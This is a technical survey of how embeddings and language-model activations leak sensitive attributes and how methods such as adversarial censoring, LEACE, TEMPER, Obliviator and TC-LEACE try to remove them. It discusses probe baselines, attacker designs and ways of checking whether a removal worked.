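A probe's high accuracy is often taken as evidence about what a language model represents. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with what Garg calls a floor, the accuracy of a simple classifier that sees only surface features of the input, such as word counts. The gap between the floor and the best possible score is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

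(probe − floor) / (best possible − floor)

The comparison confirms some claims. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict a place's location from a language model's activations for its name. Counts of short letter sequences in the names explain 61% of the variation in location, perhaps because spelling hints at the country. The probe on the largest model explains 91%, which covers 77% of the variation that the letter sequences leave unexplained. Most of that improvement must come from what the model learned in training.

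The claim about users holds up less well. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot model, to predict four attributes of the user. They took the results as evidence that the chatbot has a "user model", an internal picture of the person it is talking to, and built a dashboard that displays it during a conversation.

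In the training conversations, two language models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, played users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Garg trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequency of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Attribute | Most common value | Word and letter counts | Published probe | Counts, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's |
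|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 90% |

All four probes score within the margin of error of the word counts. The headroom is at most 8 points, so a difference of one or two points means little. Counting words in the user's messages alone worked about as well as counting them in the whole conversation, so the clues are in what the simulated users wrote. Some of these clues are habits of the model playing the user, since they help less when a different model plays the part (last column).

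Garg's result means that the probe accuracies do not prove the chatbot has a user model, because the same scores could arise if the activations only recorded which words appeared in the conversation. As Garg points out, the result does not show that the chatbot has no user model, because testing that would require conversations whose wording does not give the attribute away. The dashboard can also change the activations and so the chatbot's behaviour, which is a separate kind of evidence that word counts do not address.

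For privacy, the result changes much less. Someone who intercepts the activations can still infer the user's gender correctly in 94% of these conversations, whether or not the chatbot uses it. The word counts matter only if the attacker already has the text. The chatbot computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. Activations can make that information easier to extract, as the place names show, but they offered no clear advantage for these four attributes.

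### Conversations that real people wrote

The simulated users' attributes were unusually easy to predict. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) instead used conversations between chatbots and real people who had reported their own attributes. One collection, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the other has 26,521 conversations with people in India and the United States. The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and made sure that no person's conversations appeared in both the training and test data.

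In some of the later layers, the probes generally beat both random guessing and always giving the most common answer, but not by much. The best F1 score, averaged over groups, was around 40 out of 100 when the probe chose among all the groups. When it chose between two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, the best score was around 70. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

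They also asked a much stronger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer the attributes directly from the PRISM conversations. The scores are F1 scores, which are roughly the percentage of correct answers.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
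| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the constant answer on only two of the seven. Reporting its 68% for ethnicity without that baseline would make it look like a serious leak.

Even the probes' modest success may come only from the topic of the conversation. In PRISM, younger people talked more about looking for jobs, older people more about elections, and women and non-binary people more about gender identity and pets. The researchers compared the probes with constant and random guesses, not with a classifier that knows only the topic, so it is unclear how much information the activations add beyond the topic.

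The low scores do not mean that real conversations are safe. Each prediction used a single conversation, and an attacker with many conversations per person could do much better. In the larger collection, the researchers wrote the opening prompts for about three quarters of the conversations. The probes were linear, read only the last position in the text, and ran on the two smallest models in the study.

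### Which baseline answers which question

The right baseline depends on what the holder wants to know.

| Question | Compare the attack with |
|---|---|
| How much could a stranger learn about someone from the embedding? | The most common value |
| How much does the embedding add for someone who already knows certain facts? | Imputation from those facts, using the same auxiliary data |
| How much does it reveal beyond the task it was released for? | Chance, among people with the same task label |
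| Does the encoder's output add anything for someone who has the input? | A classifier on the raw input |

The first question is about a person's total exposure, and the second is about the new harm from sharing the embedding. The answers can differ greatly. If a chest X-ray embedding reveals only the diagnosis, as in the earlier example, a stranger's estimate of the chance that a patient with a collapsed lung has a tube rises from 7% to 39%, but the hospital that made the diagnosis learns nothing new. By the third question's standard, there is no leak, because the release was meant to reveal the diagnosis.

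A release can therefore be harmful even when the score is at or below the ceiling. Jayaraman and Evans argue that a guess based on general patterns still counts as a privacy risk if releasing a model makes the guess about an individual more accurate. Stadler and colleagues make the same point about task labels. In their photographs, people labelled "attractive" were less often male, so a service that learns only whether a face is attractive also learns something about the person's gender, which few users would expect.

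To measure new harm, the holder should train one attacker on the known facts and another on those facts plus the embedding, then test both on the same people. The common shortcut of comparing the embedding alone with the facts alone fails in the example where the embedding scored 0.72 and the label 0.75. The attacker given both can also overfit the embedding's hundreds of numbers and do worse than the one given only the facts. With few labelled people, it helps to reduce the known facts to a single imputation score and to limit how freely the attacker can use the embedding.

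Total exposure also grows with the amount of data per person. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests this by having Llama-3.3-70B predict the age group, gender and country of 1,057 chatbot users, first from 5% of each person's message history, then from 10%, and so on up to 100%. The same model had already screened the messages for disclosures, so its inferences come from text it had judged safe. The test uses no activations, but someone with embeddings can use the same design by attacking one vector per person, then five, then all of them together.

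## Removing the attribute and checking that it is gone

A holder who finds that embeddings leak a sensitive attribute can change either the encoder or the embeddings. Censoring trains the encoder to do its task while hiding the attribute. Concept erasure transforms the finished embeddings and leaves the encoder alone, so it suits people who use someone else's encoder. Either way, the removal has worked only if an attacker who trains a new model on the resulting embeddings can't recover the attribute.

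### Training the encoder against an attacker

Censoring usually adds an opponent to the training. The encoder E and a classifier C learn to predict the task label y from the embedding z = E(x). At the same time a second network D, called the discriminator, learns to predict the sensitive attribute s from the same embedding. The objective is

min over E and C, max over D: average of [γ log p_D(s | z) − log p_C(y | z)]

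D makes the first term large by giving the correct attribute a high probability. E and C are trained to make the whole expression small, which requires predicting y well and keeping D from identifying the attribute. The constant γ sets the weight of hiding the attribute relative to the task.

If D were always the best possible predictor, the first term would be smallest when z contained no information about s. But in practice D is a single, partly trained network, and the encoder needs to fool only that network.

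Song and Shmatikov tested this in 2019 on the networks whose overlearning they had measured. They trained with γ set to 1, then trained a new attacker on the censored embeddings. The last column gives the results of a stronger attack, explained below.

| Data and attribute | Task accuracy, uncensored | Task accuracy, censored | Attack, uncensored | Attack, censored | Attack after de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
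| UTKFace, race | 90.4% | 90.2% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
| FaceScrub, identity | 98.8% | 97.9% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Places365, scene type | 91.4% | 90.8% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Tweets, author | 76.2% | 58.0% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |
| Yelp reviews, author | 57.8% | 56.8% | 33.1% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| Health records, age band | 84.3% | 80.2% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 32.6% |

Race became harder to infer from the faces, but the attack's accuracy was still well above the 42.5% that comes from always naming the most common race. On the tweets, censoring lowered task accuracy by 18 points and attack accuracy by only four. In a seventh test, the task was to recognise a person from a cropped head, and the attribute was whether two heads came from the same photograph. Censoring lowered attack accuracy from 88.0% to 70.0%, close to the 68.5% from always giving the same answer, but task accuracy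 fell from 77.3% to 52.0%.

A larger γ did not help. On FaceScrub and the tweets, it reduced task accuracy and barely changed the attack's accuracy. On UTKFace and Yelp, the attack became more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the discriminator may have overpowered the rest of the training.

They also found a way to recover part of what censoring had hidden. An attacker can "de-censor" an embedding in three steps:

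1. Train a separate network on the auxiliary data to predict the attribute directly from the inputs, and record the vector z_aux that one of its layers produces for each input.
2. Train a small network T that turns the censored embedding z into something close to z_aux, by minimising |T(z) − z_aux|².
3. Train the attack on T(z) instead of z.

T sees only the censored embedding, so it cannot add information about a new person. The six extra points for race therefore came from information that the encoder had left in and the first attack had missed. On FaceScrub the de-censored attack did better than the attack on uncensored embeddings. (The printed gain and the printed total for that dataset disagree by about two points, but both lead to this conclusion.)

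Another form of censoring replaces the discriminator with a penalty on the information that z carries about both the input and the attribute. In some cases it worked much better. The attack on scene types fell to 2.3%, compared with 1.4% for a constant guess, while task accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. But the attack on race still reached 53.3%, and on the cropped heads the attack reached 82.0% even though task accuracy dropped to 29.6%. Stronger penalties often stopped the network from learning its task at all.

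Censoring also covers only the layer the developer applies it to, which matters when a phone sends an intermediate vector to a server. Song and Shmatikov censored identity in the gender network for FaceScrub. Censoring the last layer reduced gender accuracy by less than one point, but a classifier built on the third of the five layers still recognised people 5.6 points more accurately than one trained from scratch. Censoring the first layer blocked this but reduced gender accuracy by 45 points.

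These were small networks, and methods have improved since. But *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes removal by nonlinear opponents as often incomplete and their training as potentially unstable.

### Linear guardedness means equal group means

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", gives an exact solution for a less ambitious goal called linear guardedness. An embedding is linearly guarded when no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. The central theorem is that this holds exactly when every attribute group has the same mean embedding.

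One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. A linear predictor gives each person the score w · x + b. By convexity, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If all groups have the same mean μ, that average score is w · μ + b for every group, so giving everyone this one score does at least as well as the linear predictor.

Conversely, suppose that the means of two groups differ by Δ and that a share p of the people belongs to the first group. At the best constant predictor, whose weights are all zero, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)Δ. This is not zero, so a small step along Δ lowers the loss, and a linear predictor does better than the constant.

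The holder could equalise the means by shifting each group separately, but that would require knowing the attribute of every person in the release. LEACE uses labels only to fit one map, which the holder then applies to everyone:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all embeddings. The formula works from right to left.

1. **Whitening.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ. The embeddings now have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations between coordinates.
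2. **Projection.** Find the directions in which the group means differ in the whitened space. P keeps the part of the embedding that lies along them and drops the rest. There is one such direction for two groups, and there are at most k − 1 for k groups.
3. **Un-whitening.** W⁺ reverses the whitening and turns this part back into the original units. The formula subtracts the result from x.

For two groups it simplifies to

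r(x) = x − Δ · [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ]

and the expression in the first bracket is the score that the best linear attacker would use.

In the earlier photograph example, z₂ measures lighting and z₁ is the same lighting value plus 1 for women, with a little noise. Only the mean of z₁ differs between the sexes, so Δ is (1, 0). If half the people are women and the average lighting value is 0, the fraction equals z₁ − z₂ − 0.5. LEACE therefore replaces z₁ with z₂ + 0.5 and leaves z₂ unchanged. Both sexes then have a mean of 0.5 on the first coordinate.

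Setting z₁ to 0.5 for everyone would also equalise the means, but it would move the embeddings by an average squared distance of 1.29, compared with 0.29 for LEACE. The paper proves that no map that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant can equalise the means with a smaller average change than LEACE.

The paper tested erasure by removing gender from short biographies embedded with the language model BERT. Afterwards, linear classifiers could predict the subject's gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the rates at which the profession classifier recognised men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting that classifier on the erased embeddings raised the gap to 0.158, which undid much of the reduction.

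Earlier linear methods had to remove much more than LEACE. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats. To hide each word's part of speech, which has 18 categories, it deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions over 20 rounds, while LEACE deleted 17. After those 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common category would.

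### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose that after erasure two equally large groups are normally distributed on a single coordinate, both with mean 0, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with a weight of zero and performs at chance. But someone far from 0 probably belongs to the wide group. The best rule assigns people to the wide group when their squared distance from 0 exceeds 2.47. It classifies about 88% of the narrow group and 60% of the wide group correctly, or about 74% of people overall. With ten independent coordinates of this kind, the same kind of rule would be right 99% of the time.

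Even a flat boundary is of some use here. An attacker who assigns everyone above 1.57 to the wide group is right 62% of the time. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns average loss, not accuracy.

On real face embeddings, nonlinear attackers do far better than linear ones. Öztürk and colleagues applied LEACE to ArcFace embeddings to hide gender. The linear attacker's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 48.0%, but the accuracy of a neural network with four hidden layers was 95.8% before the erasure and 96.0% after.

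The guarantee also applies only to the people whose embeddings the holder used to fit the map. In the 512-coordinate example, the centres are 4.53 apart. If the holder estimates the difference between them from 500 labelled people per group, the estimate is off by a random vector with a squared length of about 2 × 512/500 = 2.05, compared with 20.48 for the true difference. Erasing the estimated direction leaves the true centres about 1.36 apart, so a linear attacker with plenty of data can still be right about 75% of the time on new people. That accuracy falls to 59% if the holder has 5,000 labelled people per group, and to 53% with 50,000.

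### Erasure that aims at nonlinear attackers

TEMPER, proposed by Öztürk and colleagues, uses a discriminator as censoring does, but applies it to finished ArcFace templates. A linear map shortens each 512-number template. During training, an auxiliary classifier learns to predict the attribute from the short template, while the map learns to make that classifier as uncertain as possible. To keep the templates useful, the map starts from the leading principal components, which already distinguish people well, and a penalty keeps two templates of the same person about as similar as they were before.

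The researchers trained every method on one face collection and tested it on others. They measured leakage as the balanced accuracy of the strongest of the four kinds of attacker described earlier. They measured usefulness as the true match rate, the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 1,000 comparisons of different people. Without any removal, this rate is 97.6%.

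| Method | True match rate, gender leakage at most 52.5% | True match rate, ethnicity leakage at most 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Best earlier method | 76.7% | 20.8% |
| Leading principal components only | 5.1% | 37.3% |

Much of the protection comes from shortening the template. With the 128 leading principal components, attackers still identify gender 93.4% of the time. With 22, this leakage drops to 58.4%, and the true match rate drops to 82.3%. Training the map against the classifier then lowers leakage to 52.2% at the same length. Over wide ranges of leakage, keeping fewer components did better than several published methods that use attribute labels, so any new method should be compared with it.

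Low accuracy from the classifier used in training does not show that the attribute is gone. In one experiment, a variant of TEMPER applied the penalty to a randomly perturbed copy of the template but stored the unperturbed version. The auxiliary classifier used in training had a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, but a neural network trained afterwards on the stored templates reached at least 62.2%.

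The published leakage figures for TEMPER also depend on the attacker's data. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on data from other people in the test collections, leakage in the two ethnicity settings where it had been lowest rose to 30.0% and 28.7%, above their 27.5% limit for "near chance". Leakage in a third setting rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. At least one gender setting stayed near chance.

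Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aimed for full statistical independence between the embedding and the attribute. They used a measure of dependence based on correlations between smooth functions of the embedding and functions of the attribute. With suitable families of functions, the measure is zero only if the two are independent. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small encoders, each of which slightly reduces this dependence while preserving the embedding's relationship with the task. On three text tests, Obliviator reduced the strongest nonlinear attacker's accuracy to about that of a constant guess, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above a constant guess.

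Hiding a tweet author's race reduced accuracy in predicting the tweet's sentiment very little when the researchers used the task labels, and more when they didn't. The loss also grew when they skewed the sample, for instance by making 80% of the "happy" tweets and 20% of the "sad" ones come from speakers of African-American English. Such a sample makes race and sentiment look more closely linked than they are, so hiding race also makes sentiment harder to predict.

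### Identity gives the attributes away

Face templates exist to identify people, which limits how completely sensitive attributes can be removed from them. If a template determines who someone is, it also determines every fixed fact about that person. As Öztürk and colleagues point out, a template that reveals identity perfectly therefore cannot be independent of sex or ethnicity. Hiding these attributes must reduce matching accuracy to some extent.

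An attacker can exploit this without training a classifier. Suppose they have transformed templates of 100 people whose ethnicity they know, and the target is one of them. At the threshold used above, TEMPER's templates that hide ethnicity have a true match rate of 79.6%, so the target's own template usually matches. There is only about a one in ten chance that any of the other 99 also matches by mistake. The attacker then looks up the ethnicity recorded for the match. Removal can protect only people for whom the attacker has no labelled template, which is why the researchers tested on new people.

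### Useful embeddings leak something beyond the task

The theorem of Stadler and colleagues mentioned earlier sets another limit, which applies to all attributes at once. If every input could have any label, an embedding that improves predictions of the task label by some factor must also improve an attacker's inference of some other attribute, beyond what the label reveals, by at least that factor.

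Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of photographs of two kinds of people, A and B, and 90% of A but only 10% of B are labelled "smiling". An embedding that predicts the label well must tell A from B. Someone who knows only that a person is labelled "smiling" can guess their kind correctly 90% of the time, while someone who also has the embedding is always right.

The attribute that leaks the most can be quite artificial. For example, among the people labelled "smiling", we can divide those of kind A into nine equally common subgroups and treat kind B as a tenth. Someone who knows only the label has a 10% chance of guessing a person's subgroup, and the embedding raises that to 20%.

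The exception is a label that is a fixed function of the input. If every photograph of kind A were labelled "smiling" and no photograph of kind B were, the embedding could be just the label and reveal nothing more. This would not help much with face recognition, where the label is the person's identity and the other attributes follow from it.

Stadler and colleagues also tested censoring one attribute at a time. For each task on their photographs, they found the attribute that leaked the most and trained the network again to hide it. That attribute then leaked less, but for every task some other attribute leaked by a larger factor than the network's improvement on its task. They call this a "whack-a-mole" effect. The theorem does not rule out hiding one chosen attribute, such as sex, if it is unrelated to the task.

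### When the task and the attribute are related

Removing even a single attribute conflicts with the task when the two are related. Suppose an embedding is one number that records only the task label, with a mean of 0 for people without the label, a mean of 4 for people with it, and a standard deviation of 2 in each group. If 80% of women and 30% of men have the label, the mean is 3.2 for women and 1.2 for men, although the embedding contains no information about sex beyond what the label provides.

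One published defence subtracts the difference between the group means, here 2, from every woman's embedding. This makes the overall means equal, but women without the label are now centred on −2 and women with it on 2, while the men remain at 0 and 4. The embedding now helps to tell women from men with the same label, which it did not do before. He and colleagues tested this defence on chest X-ray embeddings, aiming to hide the presence of chest tubes. The defence raised the conditional AUROC of a neural network attacker, which measures leakage among patients with the same diagnosis, by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the encoder.

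They proved that the conflict is general. Suppose that within each task label, the two attribute groups have the same mean embedding, μ₀ without the label and μ₁ with it. If a share π₁ of one group and π₀ of the other has the label, the overall means of the groups are

μ₀ + π₁(μ₁ − μ₀) and μ₀ + π₀(μ₁ − μ₀)

and they differ by (π₁ − π₀)(μ₁ − μ₀). Global linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero. When the task and the attribute are associated, π₁ − π₀ is not zero, so μ₁ must equal μ₀, and then a linear classifier can no longer use the embedding for the task. An embedding that keeps its linear task signal can be guarded overall or within each task label, but not both.

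Stronger erasure does not avoid the problem. A second version of the result, also proved by He and colleagues, covers full independence. If an embedding is independent of the attribute overall and still useful for a task associated with the attribute, it must reveal something about the attribute among people with the same label. This also applies to methods such as Obliviator, which aim for independence over the whole population.

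Global erasure also damages the task in a predictable way. In the example, the task AUROC is 0.92 within each sex. After the shift, women with the label and men without it are 2 apart instead of 4, and a classifier ranks such pairs correctly 76% of the time. It ranks men with the label and women without it correctly 98% of the time, which is better than before, but these pairs are much rarer when there are equal numbers of women and men. So the overall AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.83.

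### Erasing within each task label

He and colleagues therefore developed TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), which uses the same formula, but P covers up to two directions, one for the difference between the attribute groups among people with the task label and one for the difference among people without it. After this erasure, the two attribute groups have the same mean within each task label. The holder needs both the attribute and task labels to fit the map, but neither to apply it.

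The table shows AUROCs for X-ray embeddings from the encoder RAD-DINO. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, stronger attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
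| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE made a linear classifier much worse at diagnosis, especially for patients who already had a tube. The classifier's AUROC for telling these patients from people with neither condition fell from 0.949 to 0.614. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss and left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. TC-LEACE looks leakier in the last row only because its embeddings still show the diagnosis, which can be used to guess whether a patient has a tube.

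Neither method stopped an attacker who knew the diagnosis and used a neural network. The linear protection was also imperfect, partly because few patients have a tube without a collapsed lung. The map for that group was based on only about 100 images with a tube.

He and colleagues then tested 85 pairs of attributes on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, with four encoders. One attribute in each pair served as the task and the other as the sensitive attribute. After LEACE, a linear attacker on new people reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55. But an attacker who knew the task label and could also use a neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage remained after LEACE.

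TC-LEACE helped mainly when the two attributes were strongly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, it removed about two thirds of the task loss that came from comparing people in different attribute groups. In the most weakly associated third, it did slightly worse than LEACE. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

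A holder can estimate the loss from global erasure in advance by applying the example's calculation to the unerased embeddings. On CelebA, these estimates were off by about 0.003 on average. On the X-rays, the estimated loss for pairs of patients who differ in tube status was 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

Which kind of erasure to use depends on what the recipients may learn. If they are supposed to learn the diagnosis, TC-LEACE removes less of the information they need. If they should not be able to guess the tube at all, hiding the link between diagnosis and tube also removes some of the diagnostic information.

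### Checking a removal

The simplest check is to train a linear probe on the erased embeddings, but this can be useless. On the data used to fit LEACE, the probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. It was 0.5 in all of He and colleagues' tests, including those in which a neural network recovered the attribute from new people's embeddings.

A better test needs three separate groups of people. The holder fits the removal method on the first group and freezes it, trains new attackers on the transformed embeddings of the second, and tests them on the third. At least one attacker should be a neural network trained on standardised inputs, with each attribute group weighted equally. The holder should also try the de-censoring attack and attackers trained on people from the same collection as the test group.

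If a method protects templates by scrambling them, the attacker used to test it should try to unscramble them. One of the earlier methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested cuts each template into blocks and stores them in random order. Their attacker worked out the order from a statistical model of ordinary templates. When the blocks were large enough for this to work, leakage came within 11 points of the level for unprotected templates.

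A leakage score also means little without a measure of how useful the templates still are. Two of the methods in the comparison reached near-chance gender leakage because they had made everyone's templates almost identical. With one of them, the average cosine similarity was 0.995 both between templates of the same person and between templates of different people, and the true match rate was below 0.1%.

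After that, the holder should measure the conditional leakage, as described earlier. Rerunning the attacks for other sensitive attributes is also worthwhile, because hiding one attribute can make another easier to find.

### Why a mixed plot does not count

Mixed colours in a t-SNE plot drawn after the removal do not show that the attribute is gone. Suppose that the two groups differ in only one of 512 coordinates, by 4.53 standard deviations, and that the removal step only divides this coordinate by 100. The attribute then barely affects the distances between points, so the plot shows one mixed cloud. A linear probe with a weight 100 times larger on that coordinate is right 98.8% of the time, exactly as before.

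The plots in the TEMPER study, made with UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, show a second problem. After LEACE, women and men still occupied separate regions, which correctly indicated that the removal had failed. After TEMPER the two groups mixed, but they mixed just as well after the methods that had made all templates nearly identical. A mixed plot can therefore mean either that the removal succeeded or that the embedding no longer contains anything useful.

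Akbari and colleagues trained a neural network to extract gender from erased biographies, then plotted that network's internal embeddings instead of the erased ones. For several earlier methods, women and men in the same profession were still visibly separated. This is a safer way to use a plot because the network has been trained to find gender, so the plot can expose a failed removal. If the colours mix, the holder learns only that this network did not find the signal.
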